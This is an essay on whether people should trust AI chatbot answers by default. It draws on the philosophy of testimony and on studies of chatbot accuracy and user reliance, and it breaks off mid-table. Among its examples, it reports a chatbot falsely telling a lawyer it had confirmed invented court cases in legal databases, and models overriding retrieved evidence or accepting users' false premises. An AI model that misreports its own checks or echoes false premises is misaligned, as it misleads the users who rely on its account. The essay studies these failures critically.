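# Default trust in AI assertions and sanctions for false ones

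## Default trust and sanctions in human testimony

People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, and they now put many of the same questions to AI systems. In both cases, they usually have to decide how far to believe an answer before they can check it. Among people, it helps that hearers start out fairly willing to believe and that speakers who say false things tend to face sanctions when someone finds out.

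Suppose a woman wants to know whether she can take a cold remedy with her daily tablets. The pharmacist is at lunch, so she asks the man next to her in the queue, who says yes. Still unsure, she types the question into a chatbot on her phone and gets the same answer with an explanation. She could check both answers by waiting for the pharmacist, but to decide whether checking is worth the wait, she already needs some view of how likely the answers are to be true.

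That view is her credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Her default trust is the credence she gives the answer before she has specific evidence about the claim or whoever made it. The man's answer is an assertion, an utterance that presents something as true and for which others can hold the speaker to account. People dispute whether the chatbot's answer meets the second condition. Testimony is assertion considered as a source of belief or knowledge for the hearer. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on a speaker because an assertion was false, careless or insincere.

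### Reasons to believe and reasons to doubt

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. By 1973, Tony Coady was calling the two camps reductionist and anti-reductionist (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemology of Testimony*). Reductionists place the heavier burden on the hearer. Both camps accept that people need testimony. David Hume, to whom reductionism is usually traced, thought reasoning from it "even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*).

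According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only if she meets two conditions. She needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these must not ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no undefeated "defeater", meaning no evidence that the statement is false or unlikely to be true, unless other evidence has overturned it. The view is called reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. For example, a hearer might reason that she heard the speaker say something, that people who said such things have mostly turned out right, and that the statement is therefore probably true.

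Global reductionists ask for evidence that people in general tell the truth. Coady objected that nobody could collect it. To confirm that Alice is telling the truth, I may need Bill's word, and to vouch for Bill I may need Carly's, so the checking is circular or never ends. Most people also lack the time to verify more than a small fraction of what they have heard about medicine or history. Elizabeth Fricker objected that "testimony in general" groups together statements of very unequal reliability, such as people's reports of their own taste in music and their statements about politics. Local reductionists, including Fricker, therefore ask only for evidence about the particular speaker on the particular occasion.

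The local version is easier to satisfy, but critics find it too strict as well. A three-year-old has no independent evidence that her parents are reliable, but she still seems to learn from them. A traveller in a new country who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel appears entitled to believe the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement. For cases like the traveller's, Tim Kenyon has argued that the setting provides evidence even when the speaker is unknown.

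Anti-reductionists hold that hearers may trust testimony by default and need reasons only to doubt it. Thomas Reid held that God had given people two matching dispositions: to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and to believe what others tell them, the principle of credulity. Later defenders relied more on language than on God, arguing that words could hardly have kept shared meanings if most statements were not true. Coady used this argument to defend trusting testimony without first gathering evidence. Tyler Burge compared language, which preserves content between people, with memory, which preserves it within a person. His acceptance principle, as quoted in *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), entitles a hearer to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". The argument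 from language is good evidence that speakers are truthful on the whole, but much weaker evidence about any one topic or about a speaker with something to sell.

Opponents reply that default trust permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagined someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It contains a report, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence for or against the report, and believing it seems irrational. Fricker made the same point with the example of an anonymous blogger. Some anti-reductionists have partly conceded the objection and require the hearer at least to watch for signs of error.

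The camps disagree about what counts as a good reason for doubt. For a reductionist, having no evidence about the man in the queue is reason enough for the woman to withhold belief, though a pharmacist's badge, or an earlier answer of his that she had confirmed herself, would change that. An anti-reductionist thinks she needs evidence against him or his claim before she has reason to doubt, such as a warning on the leaflet or the discovery that he sells the remedy. These philosophers write mostly about justified belief, but roughly translated into credence, the reductionist's default trust is low until evidence raises it, and the anti-reductionist's is high until evidence lowers it.

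The dispute makes little practical difference with friends and known experts, because the hearer has plenty of evidence anyway. It matters more with unfamiliar speakers, but Kenyon's reply makes it matter less even there, since a traveller knows a good deal about how people answer requests for directions. The finder of the notebook has no comparable knowledge of aliens. I think somebody using a chatbot for the first time is somewhere between the traveller and the finder.

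### What hearers do in practice

Psychologists have studied how people actually treat what others tell them, whether or not they are entitled to treat it that way. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, developed truth-default theory from experiments on lie detection. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that hearers normally take a statement at face value, without first weighing whether to accept it. They don't consider the possibility of deceit unless something triggers the thought, such as a visible motive to lie, a clash with known facts, or a researcher's request to rate the speaker's honesty. His favourite illustration is that psychologists often plant assistants who pose as fellow participants in experiments, and the real participants almost never suspect them.

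Levine does not regard this as a defect. He thinks trust works well when most speakers are honest and being fooled does little harm, as in the great majority of conversations, and that suspicion makes more sense when deception is common or does serious harm. The man in the pharmacy has no evident reason to lie to the woman, but a wrong answer could hurt her badly, so her situation meets only the first condition for trust. Levine's theory is also mainly about honesty, and the man could be honest but mistaken about medicines.

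Dan Sperber and his co-authors argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against being misinformed by others. These mechanisms run alongside comprehension, mostly at a low level. They therefore reject the idea that people trust first and scrutinize only on special occasions. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but loosely watch each other's paths and pay closer attention when someone lurches.

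In an experiment that bears directly on the disagreement, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a distraction interfered with the signal, participants later tended to remember false statements as true, as we would expect if the mind accepts first and rejects afterwards. But knowing that a Monishna is not a star is of no use to anyone. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as that Patrick is a good father, and found no automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues conclude that we can learn little about ordinary conversation from Gilbert's result. That seems right about the experiment, but it doesn't explain why Levine's participants were unsuspecting.

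They also raise a harder question for any theory of default trust, which is how a hearer would recognise the circumstances that call for doubt if she were not already watching for them. Their answer suggests a way to bring the theories closer. To understand a statement, a hearer has to call up some related beliefs, and she may then notice a contradiction without deliberately looking for one. For example, someone who thought Gil was a doctor and is told that he is 22 notices that the two do not fit. A hearer could detect some of Levine's triggers in this way. But she can only notice conflicts with what she already knows, and the woman asked her question because she knew little about the medicines.

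A third account, the adaptive lie detector account, has no default. On this view, people weigh the information they have by how diagnostic they think it is, and use the same process to judge that someone is lying as to judge that someone is telling the truth. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare this account with truth-default theory and find that the two predict much the same behaviour in many situations, which makes them hard to tell apart by observing whom people believe.

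### Competence, sincerity and the price of a false assertion

Trusting someone's word involves assuming that she knows the answer and that she means to share it. Sperber and colleagues call these qualities competence and benevolence; the second is close to what philosophers usually call sincerity. A speaker can have one without the other, and both vary with the subject and the occasion. A dealer who knows Japanese prints well may give excellent advice about them except when she is selling one. The man in the queue is probably sincere but probably not competent, so studying his face for signs of lying would not help the woman.

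Sperber and colleagues accept that observers are bad at detecting lies from behaviour, even after training. Levine finds that people do much better when they can check a statement against facts and motives, but they often can't do this until later. Late discovery cannot undo the harm to the first hearer, but it allows people to punish the speaker, and a speaker who expects punishment has a reason to be truthful. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) defends roughly this connection against Kourken Michaelian, arguing that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance.

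Paul Faulkner treats the connection between trust and sanctions as part of trust itself. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) summarizes his distinction between predictive and affective trust. A person has predictive trust in a thermometer when she depends on it and expects it to be right. In affective trust, the hearer also expects the speaker to be moved by her dependence on him. Social norms support that expectation, because a speaker who lets her down risks losing his reputation.

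The mildest sanction is that the hearer stops believing the speaker. This requires no institution and hardly any effort. Vervet and rhesus monkeys do something like it when they ignore alarm calls from an animal that has raised several false alarms, although Sperber and colleagues caution that the monkeys may be treating the calls as noise. How much a human speaker loses depends on how much he wanted that hearer to believe him in future. The man in the queue will probably never meet the woman again, so he loses almost nothing.

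Gossip damages a speaker's reputation even among people who never heard the false statement. Three-year-olds choosing between informants already consider what others have told them about an informant's character, as well as what they have seen. Álvarez and Espinosa observe that a person with a reputation for untruthfulness also loses other social goods that depend on trust. Scientific communities have a more organised system, in which researchers gain credit or are disgraced for the claims they publish.

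An employer can take away a speaker's income and position. A pharmacist who gives careless advice risks a reprimand or her job, even if the customer never complains to anyone else. A court can go further and order compensation, though it normally requires a recognised legal wrong and evidence connecting the speaker to it. Álvarez and Espinosa contrast a faulty speedometer, which nobody blames, with a health professional who fails to diagnose a common disease and may face legal liability if the patient is harmed.

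All four sanctions can fall on the pharmacist, but only the first can fall on the man in the queue, and barely. Yet most people would give his answer some weight, probably because he has no motive to mislead them (people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, as Levine puts it) and has habits of truthfulness formed where lying did have bad consequences for him. The threat of punishment on this occasion can't be the reason. Sanctions also affect honesty and competence, the two things a hearer assumes, in different ways. A speaker who expects to be caught and minds the penalty can stop lying at once, but he can't become competent at once, so if he is ignorant, a penalty can at most make him look the matter up or say that he doesn't know.

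### How a chatbot comes to give an answer

The chatbot produces its yes differently. It uses a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. The model selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, often on human ratings, so that it produces more answers of the kind people rated highly. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, but the model still composes the wording the same way.

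A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. Hallucinations occur partly because the first stage of training favours text that resembles human writing, and a false sentence about two medicines can resemble human writing as closely as a true one. They are more likely where the training text is sparse or wrong. Human ratings only partly help, since a rater may miss an error or prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. Álvarez and Espinosa add that the fluency of such systems makes their output look like expert communication, although the systems have no qualifications.

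Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, applies his theory to this situation, beginning with students who used references that an AI system had hallucinated. An invented reference can have a plausible author, title and journal, so it may raise no doubt until someone looks for the article.

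## How much a user should believe at the outset

Anti-reductionists say that a user may believe a person by default. If she may also believe a chatbot by default, she does nothing wrong by not looking up the references it gives her. Whether she may believe it by default depends on what justifies default trust.

Reid based default trust in testimony on a God-given disposition to tell the truth, which nobody attributes to a language model. Burge's principle covers statements that someone presents as true, and philosophers dispute whether a chatbot presents anything as true. The argument from language applies better to chatbots. If most human writing is true, a program that imitates it will often produce true sentences. But the argument gives only weak support for trusting statements on any single topic, and even weaker support for trusting sentences that no human wrote. Reductionists would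 ask the woman in the pharmacy what evidence she has that this chatbot is reliable about medicines.

### Five ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P. D. Magnus argues that the usual ways of getting such evidence mostly fail. He believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, although a website is neither sincere nor insincere, and he asks whether he could trust a chatbot even that much. He then tests whether five methods people use to judge online claims work on a chatbot.

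People often believe a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be such an authority, because it has a model of how people talk and no model of the things they talk about. He agrees with those who call its output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. For example, he imagines a language model trained on everything people have written about chess, including gossip. It might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move, or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. He also mentions two lawyers a judge fined in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, the chatbot replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting.

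A plausible style is a sign of knowledge in human authors because people usually pick up the vocabulary of physics while learning some physics. A language model acquires the vocabulary whether or not its statements about physics are right, so its style is not a sign of knowledge.

A reader can still reject a chatbot's claim because it is implausible. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and he could tell from the thesis's name alone that this was wrong. He doesn't think a reader can believe a claim because it sounds reasonable, however. That may be enough when the speaker is a sincere person and little is at stake, but a chatbot does not mark its guesses as guesses.

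A reader who knows part of a subject can also test a source on that part and trust it on the rest if it does well. Magnus calls this calibration, but spot-checking is a clearer name because "calibration" usually means a match between confidence and accuracy. Spot-checking works on people because it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then terrible ones about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. When he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. The earlier questions about inductive risk, which a careful user would ask as a check, had primed it to make things up.

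Sampling, the last method, means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus sees little gain in asking several chatbots, or the same one several times. He wonders why a user who consults traditional sources too would need the chatbot.

He cautiously concludes that many familiar methods work poorly on chatbots, and that a person who trusts one should be able to explain why. But his case against spot-checking shows only that a few questions from one user are a poor guide. A researcher who asks thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation, avoids most of the problems.

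### Whether chatbots have a model of the world

The argument about authority depends on the premise that a chatbot models only discourse. Magnus discusses an apparent counterexample, in which Kenneth Li and his collaborators trained a small language model on records of Othello games and found good evidence that it represented the state of the board internally when it suggested a move. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on game records, whereas a chatbot's training text also includes the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, so any model of the board would be part of its model of discourse, where other associations could overwhelm it. But this reply allows that a chatbot might have a model of the board. If that model usually guides the answer, a user can rely on it even if it is part of a model of discourse, and researchers can measure how often other associations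 override it.

Philosophers have since attacked the premise more directly. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) reviews several of their arguments, including Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a word's history can secure its reference even when a language model produces it. Ruyant, who is closer to Magnus, holds that the systems represent appropriate ways of talking, not the world. Reynolds takes no side because he thinks the dispute doesn't settle what a user needs to know. For example, a model's word "Pope" may refer to the Pope even if the model names a dead man as the current one.

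On his account, it matters more whether the facts can affect the answer, which he calls answerability. A model trained on text inherits some answerability from the people who wrote and corrected that text, but once training ends, new events can't affect its answers that way. Web search provides a live route, and so does running code, since the system can detect a failed test and revise the program. A live route alone is not enough to repair errors, because the check must also be sufficiently independent of the answer and the revision must improve it. Reynolds's paper is conceptual and its predictions still need testing, but it explains Magnus's trust in the shop's website quite well. Although the website doesn't understand stock, the page normally changes when the stock does.

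Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much web search contributes to chatbots' accuracy on current news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published that day in six languages. The models tested both ways were 89–97% accurate with web search and 51–61% accurate without it.

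Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%, and the events happened after the models' training ended. To reach 51% without search, a model had to draw on general knowledge of how such events go, or on hints in the wording of the options. Suzgun and colleagues designed the wrong options to prevent elimination, but they can't have removed every hint. With search, a system that found the right article almost always took the right answer from it, and misreading accounted for only about 3% of errors. Magnus had said that real citation requires looking things up in a database, which early chatbots didn't do and the systems with search did. But in about 8% of the errors, the model had relevant evidence and overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, much as Magnus would expect. The 3% and 8% are rough, because three language models sorted the errors and all three agreed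 on only 55% of them.

The premise therefore looks too strong for a chatbot that searches, and some philosophers think it was never needed. Marchal, Chan and colleagues, who work at Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, side with reliabilism in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that view, an AI system does not need to understand the truth as long as it reliably tracks it.

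### From reliability to credence

Reliability affects a user's credence through Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim p:

odds of p after the system says p = prior odds of p × P(says p if p is true) / P(says p if p is false)

The prior odds are the odds the user would have given p before seeing the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's answer is p in 0.9 of the cases where p is true and in 0.1 of the cases where it is false. That answer multiplies the prior odds by 9. If a claim has a prior of 0.5, its odds go from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1, and the user's credence rises to 0.9. If a claim has a prior of 0.01, its odds go from 1 to 99 up to 9 to 99, and credence rises only to about 0.08. The user should believe the first claim and still think the second is probably false,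 even though the system is equally reliable on both.

A user can have good reason to believe a surprising answer if the system's mistakes are spread over many possible answers. Suppose she asks which of 100 equally likely towns hosted a meeting, and the system is right nine times in ten. Each town starts with a probability of 0.01. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 99 towns, the chance that the system names Lyon when the meeting was elsewhere is about 0.001, so once it names Lyon, her credence should be 0.9. If she asks a yes-or-no question instead, there is only one wrong answer, so the chance that the system gives it is the full 0.1, and she has less reason to believe a surprising answer.

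A model's answer can be less reliable when the question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in some of their questions, as a user who misremembered the news might. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. If that model accepts true premises 90% of the time (an invented figure), its agreement mostly repeats the user's own assumption. It multiplies the odds that the premise is true by only 1.4, so a user who gave the premise a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.58.

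By the same rule, she should ignore any feature that is equally common in true and false answers. If 95% of a chatbot's true answers are fluent and 95% of its false ones are too, fluency multiplies the odds by 1 and should not change her credence. This is Magnus's point about style, expressed as a ratio. Ignoring such features may be hard in practice. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, studied chatbots of 2023 and noticed that ChatGPT's answers appeared word by word, as if a person were typing, and used the pronoun "I". They argue that such features encourage trust without making it any better founded.

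Frequent citations may not be a reliable sign that a chatbot is accurate. Across their six chatbots, Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third. Six models are too few to establish much, and comparing models doesn't show whether a given model is right more often when it cites something than when it doesn't.

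### Which error rate to use

To apply the rule, a user needs estimates of the two probabilities, but an answer belongs to many groups, each with its own error rate. The woman's answer came from a particular version of a particular chatbot, was about medicines, and responded to her own wording. The chatbot may also have searched the web first. The difficulty of choosing which group to use is known as the reference-class problem. A narrower group resembles her case more closely, but it is less likely that anyone has tested it.

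Magnus thinks it makes no sense to quote one reliability percentage for chatbots in general, or even to expect last month's figure for one chatbot to hold. Engineers adjust the systems between major updates. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved overall, or someone may have fixed only that answer.

Suzgun and colleagues' results show how much accuracy can vary within a single research project. The ranges below cover different models or languages, except in the free-response row, where they cover different graders.

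| What varied | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3 Flash: 95.6% | GPT-4o mini: 69.0% |
| Language | Five languages other than Hindi: 88.9–91.3% | Hindi: 79.3% |
| Form of answer (one-day check, April 2026) | Multiple choice: 86.9% | Free response: 70.2–71.1% |
| Access to search | With search: 89–97% | Without search: 51–61% |
| Wording of the question | Accurate premise: 88–96% | False premise: 19–70% |

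The free-response figures are the most relevant to chatbot users, who aren't given five options to choose from. They imply an average error rate of nearly 30% on short factual questions about the day's news, across six models of differing quality. The strongest models lost less accuracy than the weakest without the options. All the scores may somewhat overstate the systems' accuracy, since the BBC's stories are easier to find on the web than most local reporting.

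The models wrote and reasoned well in Hindi, but the Hindi result arose because their searches often led to English pages that covered the same subject with different details. A BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant mariners as 7%, but the models answered from English sources, which gave 10–12%. Systems from all four companies made similar substitutions. This supports Magnus's doubts about sampling, because two chatbots that rely on the same mistaken page do not provide independent evidence.

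The figures also go out of date quickly. The researchers were testing GPT-5, but in April they graded the free responses with a newer model, GPT-5.4.

### Errors in whole answers

Most chatbot answers contain more than one fact, and researchers need a different scoring rule for them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the responses in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a "significant" issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

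The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses, but significant accuracy problems in only 20%. The accuracy figure differed little between the four assistants. Sourcing problems, such as missing sources and citations that do not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of responses. They were also the reason Gemini's overall rate of 76% was so much higher than the others'.

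Even 20% is a rate per response, not per claim. If each response made five claims and the errors were independent, an error rate of about 4% per claim would put an error in one response in five. The raters may also have been strict, because they worked for broadcasters that want AI companies to treat their journalism better and were often judging how an assistant had used their own material. Still, many of the mistakes were clear-cut. For example, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

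The results also varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of responses had a significant issue when the question was how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, compared with 47% when it was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions that mixed fact with opinion.

The BBC ran a smaller test in December 2024. By the second round, the share of its responses with any significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%, although ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The first round used paid or enterprise versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress. The EBU still relied on the 2025 figures when it called for rules on AI and news in July 2026 (Advanced Television,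 *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

Error rates mean less when a system can decline to answer and the scoring hides how often it did. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions, answers 60 and is right on 54. It answered 54% of the questions correctly, but 90% of its answers are right, and the second number is more useful to someone who has received an answer. The two numbers would have been almost identical in the EBU and BBC study, because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, about 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found a sharper change in tests that the EBU and BBC cite, with non-responses falling from 31% in August 2024 to none a year later. A pharmacist who admits ignorance when she is unsure makes her other answers more informative, and users don't get that help from a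 chatbot that almost always answers.

### The case for a default

Despite these figures, AI answers to common questions are now fairly safe to believe when the facts are stable. In March 2023, ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1802, about three centuries late, according to Heersmink and colleagues, who still judged chatbots' responses at the time generally accurate. By February 2026, the best systems were correctly answering more than nine in ten multiple-choice questions about events only hours old, and most questions people ask are easier. A user who demanded separate evidence for each answer would give up much correct information to avoid a few errors.

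Outside testers can put 2,100 questions to an AI system and publish its score, which gives a user a kind of evidence she lacks about most strangers. A strict reductionist will object that she learns the test results through testimony too, but she also learns what a pharmacist's badge means that way. Marchal and colleagues include demonstrated competence among the properties that would make an AI system worth trusting, and independent tests are the most obvious way to demonstrate it. However, the tests support trust only on the kinds of question they cover, so a good score on news questions is little evidence of accuracy about medicines.

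Sources that a user can open also count in favour of trusting an assistant by default, because she can use them to check a doubtful claim. ChatEurope (2026), a group of European media organisations, runs a news chatbot that answers only from articles chosen by editors and links to them. The group reports that this works as long as the articles cover the question, and works best when the user names a topic, place and period. This is the operator's own account, and it includes no error rate. Many of the chatbot's users also wanted advice about their own circumstances, which no news article could give.

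A link helps only if it supports the claim and somebody follows it. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 30–50% of individual statements in medical answers may have lacked adequate support from their sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a 2026 survey in which only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

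A high default level of trust is therefore reasonable for well-worded questions about common and settled matters, however much users actually trust AI. The default should be much lower for breaking news, obscure details and answers the user has hinted at. This view is closer to Fricker's local reductionism than to Reid's principle of credulity, because it bases trust on the AI's record of accuracy and limits it roughly to the subjects that record covers.

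The woman in the pharmacy has a common question, but it is a yes-or-no question, and she may have worded it in a way that shows she hopes for a yes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she was 80% confident the two medicines are safe together, and that the chatbot says yes for 95% of safe combinations and 30% of unsafe ones. If it says yes, her confidence should rise to about 93%. That would be enough to settle a bet, but it leaves about a 7% chance of a harmful combination, so she should wait for the pharmacist.

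## How much users believe at the outset

Whether someone like the woman in the pharmacy waits to check depends on how much she believes the chatbot. Researchers measure this in three ways. Pollsters ask people whether they trust AI answers. Experimenters show people a particular answer and ask how likely it is to be right, which comes closest to measuring credence. They also observe reliance, which is what people do with an answer, such as copying it or looking it up elsewhere. The results often disagree. For example, the woman could tell a pollster that she distrusts chatbots, but still think the answer on her screen is probably right and take the tablet without checking.

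### Trust in surveys

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter in the Reuters Institute's yearly report on digital news, found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. The report used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette reports that 6% of people in the UK trust news from chatbots.

Trust was much higher among chatbot users (44%) than among non-users (17%). The overall figure of 20% implies that about one respondent in nine counted as a user, so "users" probably means the 10% who get news from a chatbot every week. Many more people use chatbots for other things. The gap doesn't show that using a chatbot raises trust, because people who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them.

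Surveys about search summaries produce higher figures. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). Of these, 54% had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week, and half of those said they trusted such answers "strongly" or "somewhat". The Pew Research Center found a similar share in the United States, where 53% of people who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot.

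In the six-country survey, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT and about 17% distrusted it. The 29% is a share of the whole sample, including people who had never used ChatGPT or had no opinion of it, so it doesn't show that people trust search summaries more.

The broadest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It is also the vaguest, since a respondent asked about "AI systems" might have had in mind a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. It found 46% willing to trust such systems. Yet about two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, so many people rely on AI without professing much trust in it.

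In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults how far they agreed with the statement "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise". This is close to default trust, the anti-reductionist position. The average was 3.10 on a five-point scale, near the midpoint, but answers varied widely, so many respondents probably make this assumption and many don't. All of them used AI at least monthly, and about four in five had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, so they were answering from experience.

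Many users also believe they can spot the errors. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* describes a May 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 29% of American adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly. Of those users, 56% were confident they could tell true from false in what they read.

### Estimates of whether an answer is right

Experiments suggest that much of this confidence is misplaced. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants 40 questions each, together with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which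 the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

Participants generally thought the models were more accurate on the exam questions than they were. The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence fairly evenly, which left GPT-3.5 right on 55% of them and PaLM2 on 50%. Someone with a fair idea of how these models did on ordinary exam questions could have overestimated their accuracy on this selection.

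The selection doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that their explanations left out.

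In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Participants gave lower estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", which is reasonable if the wording indicates how likely the answer is to be right. But they also gave higher estimates to longer explanations. The extra length did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so length, like fluency, should not have changed their estimates.

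When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the truth. A chatbot that reported its doubts accurately might therefore help users a good deal, though not necessarily to find the right answer. Participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate in those cases.

Warren and colleagues tested a similar idea on 5,151 American adults in June 2025. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving either a correct or a wrong answer to a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high, and the wrong gardening answer recommended daily watering, although a snake plant's soil should dry out between waterings.

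People rated chatbot answers shown in screenshots on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Correct answers scored 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Some screenshots included a confidence label, such as "high confidence" or a figure of 85% or 30%. Answers labeled high-confidence scored 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence scored 3.62. The labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned them regardless of whether the answers were correct.

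Interviews with eight AI users suggest that confidence percentages are hard to use partly because people interpret them differently. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to, although the percentage doesn't show that any check was made.

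Participants rated medical answers slightly lower than the others (3.60, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for mathematics). This fits with people being more careful about their health, but each topic had only one question, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of sign no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence sign, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong.

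Like any study based on a screenshot, the experiment is limited because participants had not asked the question themselves and were not going to take the tablets. Several authors also worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, though the results do not make chatbot design look good.

### What people do with an answer

In the exam experiments, Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to choose an answer themselves, and in 82% of cases the participants chose the model's. This was sensible, because when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Reliance can be reasonable even when people's estimates are poor, if they have no better information.

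Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the effects of AI advice that is usually wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model that the researchers had chosen partly because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

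In the first two experiments, people without AI left 36% and 44% of the questions unanswered, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI. The other three experiments also paid some participants for accuracy, with ten cents for a right answer, a ten-cent loss for a wrong one, and no gain or loss for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
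|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, no confidence ratings | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
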